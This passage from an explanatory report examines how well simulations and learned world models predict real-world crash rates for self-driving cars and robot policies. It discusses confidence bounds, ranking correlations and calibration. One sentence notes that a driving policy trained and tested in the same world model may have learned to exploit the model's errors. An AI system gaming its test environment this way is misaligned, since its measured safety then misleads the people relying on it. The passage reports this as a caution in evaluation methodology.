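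The perfect result in the first row is less surprising than it looks, because many of these crashes began when a driver ran a red light, drifted out of the lane or turned without a safe gap. Software that follows the rules and stays in its lane would avoid them without any emergency skill. The result is still useful because such mistakes kill people. But with no failures in 52 simulations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of almost 6% on the failure rate. The 95% interval for the 82% result is about 66% to 92%.

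Several simplifications could change individual outcomes. The simulated sensors performed as they do on average, and the simulations left out most of the surrounding traffic because police reports rarely describe it. The researchers ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result, but the outcomes hardly varied because every run used the same reconstruction. They note that some crashes were narrowly avoided, so a slightly different speed or position might have led to a collision.

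The Chandler simulations also can't give a crash rate, because they leave out crashes that only the automated car would cause. Suppose software prevents 90% of human drivers' fatal crashes, cutting the rate from 0.018 to 0.0018 per million miles. If it also causes one new fatal crash per 100 million miles, or 0.01 per million, the total is 0.0118 per million, a reduction of only 34%.

Waymo's later road record supports the simulated pattern of which crashes remain, since its advantage over human drivers is much larger at intersections than in front-to-rear crashes. But the record doesn't test the 82% figure, because it covers mostly less severe crashes and newer software. A direct check would be to publish a simulated forecast of minor crashes for each new release and compare it with the release's actual minor crashes on the road.

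### Learned world models

A learned world model is a neural network that generates what a car's cameras would see next, given the car's actions. Developers are starting to replace all or part of conventional simulators with these models. For example, *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaces the part of AlpaSim that produces camera images.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) has the most relevant comparison with real driving. It tested six versions of a driving policy in a world model and in real cars for hazardous lane changes and late braking. Both tests ranked the versions in the same order. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because one test scored good driving and the other counted faults. With only six versions, the 95% intervals for the strength of the correlation are about 0.24 to 0.99 and 0.09 to 0.98.

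This is encouraging for choosing between versions, but it doesn't show that crashes happen as often in the model as on the road. Ordinary driving videos contain few collisions, so the Xiaomi researchers added crashes from conventional simulators and artificially generated hazards to the training data. That should make simulated crashes more realistic, but the training data no longer reflect how often hazards occur on the road.

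The researchers also used the world model to train a policy further. The trained policy's collision rate was 0.4% in 1,000 new test scenes, compared with 1.2% for the best existing policy. But the world model appears to have generated both the training and the test, so the policy may partly have learned to exploit the model's errors. *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that road testers noticed better driving after similar training with another world model, but gives no road-test figures.

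Robot experiments show how a simulator can rank policies well and still get their failure rates wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated and real success rates for a robot arm had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, yet the simulator was too pessimistic about both. In *ProWorld* (2026), a world model's success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with real ones across 12 combinations of policy and task. The fitted line was

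simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points

If this line held for very reliable policies, one that fails in 1% of real attempts would fail in about 8.3% of simulated ones, and one that fails in 0.1% would fail in 7.6%. Their real failure rates differ tenfold, but their simulated rates would differ by less than 10%. Even with a correlation of 0.95, simulation would therefore be of little use for estimating how often a policy that rarely fails would fail in reality.
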